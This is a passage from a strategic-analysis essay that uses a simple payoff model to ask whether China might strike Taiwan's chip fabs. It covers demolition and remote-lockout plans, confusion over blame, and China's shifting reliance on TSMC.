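| Destroys the fabs without invading | −5 − R | −1 − R | +3 − R |

If G is 4, a strike makes China worse off even without retaliation, but if G is 8, only retaliation worth more than 3 would deter China. Donald Trump was relying on L, China's loss of the fabs, when he told Bloomberg in July 2024, as McKinney recounts, that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because "they don't want to lose all those chip plants". He may have been right, but this deterrent weakens as China finds other sources of chips.

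The broken nest also includes threats to hit chip factories on the mainland and to impose sanctions. These would still raise R if Taiwan and the United States extended them to cover a strike as well as an invasion. Losing SMIC would also cut China's own supply of AI chips, so China would gain less ground on the United States.

Retaliation may be less likely once the fabs are gone. Yadav and Reason suggest that the United States would have less material reason to fight for Taiwan after losing the industry there. Pham and Scholten expect that having fabs in the United States would also make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan's. Those American fabs would reduce G too, because a strike would do less damage to American AI. Suppose G fell from 8 to 6 and R from 4 to 2, while L stayed at 5. G − L − R would be −1 both before and after, so the new fabs would have protected American AI without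 making a strike less attractive to China.

When Taiwan is worth more to Beijing than what China would lose in the war, invading beats striking, even if Taiwan destroys the fabs. A strike alone is better only if Beijing thinks it would lose too much in a war and expects mild retaliation for the strike. Suppose China would lose 12 in the war, G is 8 and R is only 1. Without the broken nest, an invasion is worth +6 and a strike +2. If Taiwan would certainly destroy the fabs during an invasion, the invasion is worth only +1, and the strike becomes China's best option. So the broken nest could also remove a reason for China to spare the fabs, though only in the unlikely case that Beijing expected almost no punishment for a strike.

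The automatic device that McKinney and Harris proposed would add another danger, because a large missile strike might look like the start of an invasion and set it off. China could hit a few fabs, and Taiwan's own device might then destroy the others. If G were larger than L, Beijing would even have a reason to fake preparations for a landing. Faking them would be dangerous because it might start the war, but a demolition plan still should not give the enemy a reason to set it off.

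### Confusion over who destroyed a fab

If both sides had plans to destroy the same building, people might not know whom to blame if it exploded. China could say that Taiwan's device had gone off by accident or that American agents had set it off. Many people in Taiwan have already heard, through a Chinese campaign that began in 2021, that Washington would blow up TSMC. Yadav and Reason expect the Communist Party to tell the public that it had tried to save the industry and that "separatists" chose to destroy it. They were writing about a demolition carried out by Taiwan, but China could use the same story to hide its own.

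yam News' *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese article whose title asks whether America or the Chinese Communist Party would destroy TSMC in a war, shows how muddled the subject already is. It reports that O'Brien, after saying America would never let China have the fabs, clarified three times that only the Communist Party would really destroy them. His clarifications evidently didn't settle the matter, since the article appeared in August 2026 and still posed the question.

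Confusion would help China by making retaliation less certain. Suppose G is 8, L is 5 and R is 6, so a strike is worth −3. If Beijing saw only a 40 percent chance that Washington would blame it firmly enough to retaliate, the expected harm from retaliation would fall to 2.4 and the strike would be worth +0.6.

A volley of missiles would leave little doubt about who destroyed the fabs, because radar would track the missiles and investigators would find the wreckage. Responsibility would be least clear if a single fab burned during a crisis, or if several failed on the same night after fighting had begun. A hidden attack on one fab would gain China very little, though, so a G of 8 is unrealistic in that case. Taiwan could reduce the doubt by stating publicly that its fabs contain no explosives and letting foreign partners check, but it would then give up the threat to demolish them.

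### American talk about destroying the fabs

Washington would want to condemn a Chinese strike as an attack on civilian factories that everyone should leave alone. A Chinese spokesman could answer by quoting O'Brien and Colby, who said that these factories should not survive a Chinese takeover. Sacks, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to such talk because of its effect on the Taiwanese public, but such talk could also weaken the American case with other governments.

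The Chinese answer would be a weak argument. O'Brien and Colby were talking about keeping the fabs from an invader, and neither said that anyone may attack them in peacetime. What Americans say about a factory also doesn't affect whether it is a lawful military target. But an audience that already distrusts Washington may not care much about the distinction, especially now that Colby is a senior Pentagon official.

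O'Brien's statement might also change how Beijing expects America to respond, but the effect on R is probably small because the statement can be read two ways. If the United States would rather lose the fabs than see China hold them, Beijing might infer that America believes it could survive without them and might retaliate less for their loss. But O'Brien wanted to keep the fabs from China because he thought they were enormously valuable, which could suggest that America would retaliate severely.

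The United States could also destroy the fabs itself. Doomberg's *Flipping the Script* quotes a scenario in which China tightens its control over Taiwan but lets the island's AI chips keep flowing to the United States. The White House realises that it would now have to escalate, and that it could in theory destroy or disable TSMC's fabs. If it did, China would gain G and lose L without launching a missile strike that the United States could punish. Before destroying the fabs, an American president would have to be very sure that China was about to use them itself.

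### Locking the machines instead

Remote shutdown of the lithography machines would change the results for both an invasion and a strike. Taiwan could reverse the shutdown after a victory, which makes the threat more credible, but Chinese leaders might hope to reverse it too. If they gave themselves a 40 percent chance of success, their expected loss would fall from 5 to 3. With G at 0, China would then break even by invading, and any AI motive would make invasion a net gain.

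McKinney stated the general problem in 2024: "The less locked the outcome, the less effective the deterrent." He was answering critics who wanted to keep the fabs intact because destroying them would make the worst outcome permanent, and he argued that this permanence is what deters. But he didn't discuss an advantage of disabling the machines reversibly instead of destroying the fabs. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could then offer to restart the machines if China withdrew, which would give Beijing a reason to stop a war it had already begun.

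A lock on the machines would make a false alarm much less useful to China, though it would not stop missiles. If Beijing frightened Taiwan into shutting down its machines, TSMC could restart them once the danger had passed. American labs might lose weeks of chip supply rather than years, so China's gain, G, would be close to zero. Its loss, L, would also be small, since Chinese phone makers would soon be getting processors again.

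Hackers could target the shutdown command, which might let them stop the machines without breaking them. ASML could also find it hard to tell a hacker's command from a genuine one during a crisis. No public evidence shows that anyone has hijacked the command. The risk would be a reason to require more than one person's approval for a shutdown, although each extra approval would slow a shutdown during a real Chinese invasion.

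### Would China gain or lose on balance?

Whether a strike could ever benefit China depends first on whether its gain in AI (G) is larger than its losses (L). Trade and production figures can help estimate L, which has to include losses in phones, computers and cars as well as AI. These losses may be far larger than the gain. That is the best reply to Thompson, and it is very likely correct in the short run.

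China may be reducing its dependence on Taiwan's fabs for AI chips. Sherry Hsiao reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) that Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. A ban would mean that China had already accepted some of the loss it would suffer if the fabs were destroyed. If the ban also covered phone processors, L would fall much further. American chip sales increase China's potential loss. According to Pham and Scholten, Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, and each one that came to rely on it would have more to lose.

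Hsiao takes the possible ban as evidence that China does not want Taiwan for its fabs, since a government planning to capture them would have less reason to reduce its companies' reliance on them. This seems right, but a government that expected to destroy the fabs in a strike, or to lose them in a war, would also have reason to reduce that reliance. Stockpiles of Taiwanese phone processors or spare parts for chipmaking machines would be ambiguous evidence of a planned strike too, because China has reason to prepare for more export controls anyway.

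Other signs suggest that some people in Beijing would like TSMC to survive. yam News describes an article by 湖畔看局, a Beijing account on Taiwan affairs, which promises that TSMC would keep its management autonomy after unification and gain access to the mainland's huge market. The article may only have been an attempt to win over Taiwanese readers. The Chinese embassy in Washington was less friendly, however. According to Domino Theory, the embassy posted in 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, that a Chinese satellite system could observe Hsinchu's science park, where TSMC has its headquarters. The post was formally a warning to "separatist forces". Even if it was also a threat to the fabs, Beijing may still prefer not to destroy them.

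Evidence about G is much harder to get because G depends on what Chinese leaders fear. Suppose losing the fabs cost China 3 percent of its GDP in each of three years, or 9 percent of one year's output in total, and a strike lowered the chance of lasting American dominance by five percentage points. Before counting retaliation, the strike would break even if Beijing valued avoiding that dominance at 1.8 years of GDP. A leader who saw AI as an ordinary industry would never value it so highly, but one who expected American AI to end the Communist Party's rule might value it at far more.

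So the threat of enormous damage to China's economy might not be enough to deter Beijing. Defense Priorities makes the same point about unification, for which it thinks Beijing may accept enormous economic costs. The most useful evidence would be the leadership's private assessments of American AI, especially whether it expects a lead that China could never close. Trade statistics can't show this, and Chinese leaders' public statements so far give little sign that they expect such a lead.

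Washington could also try to reduce G. If Chinese leaders came to fear American AI, the assurances about Taiwan's status that McKinney and Harris proposed would no longer be enough, because waiting would seem dangerous even if Taiwan never moved towards independence. The United States would have to offer commitments on AI itself, such as limits that both countries could verify. Taiwan could not make that offer, even though its fabs would be at risk without it.
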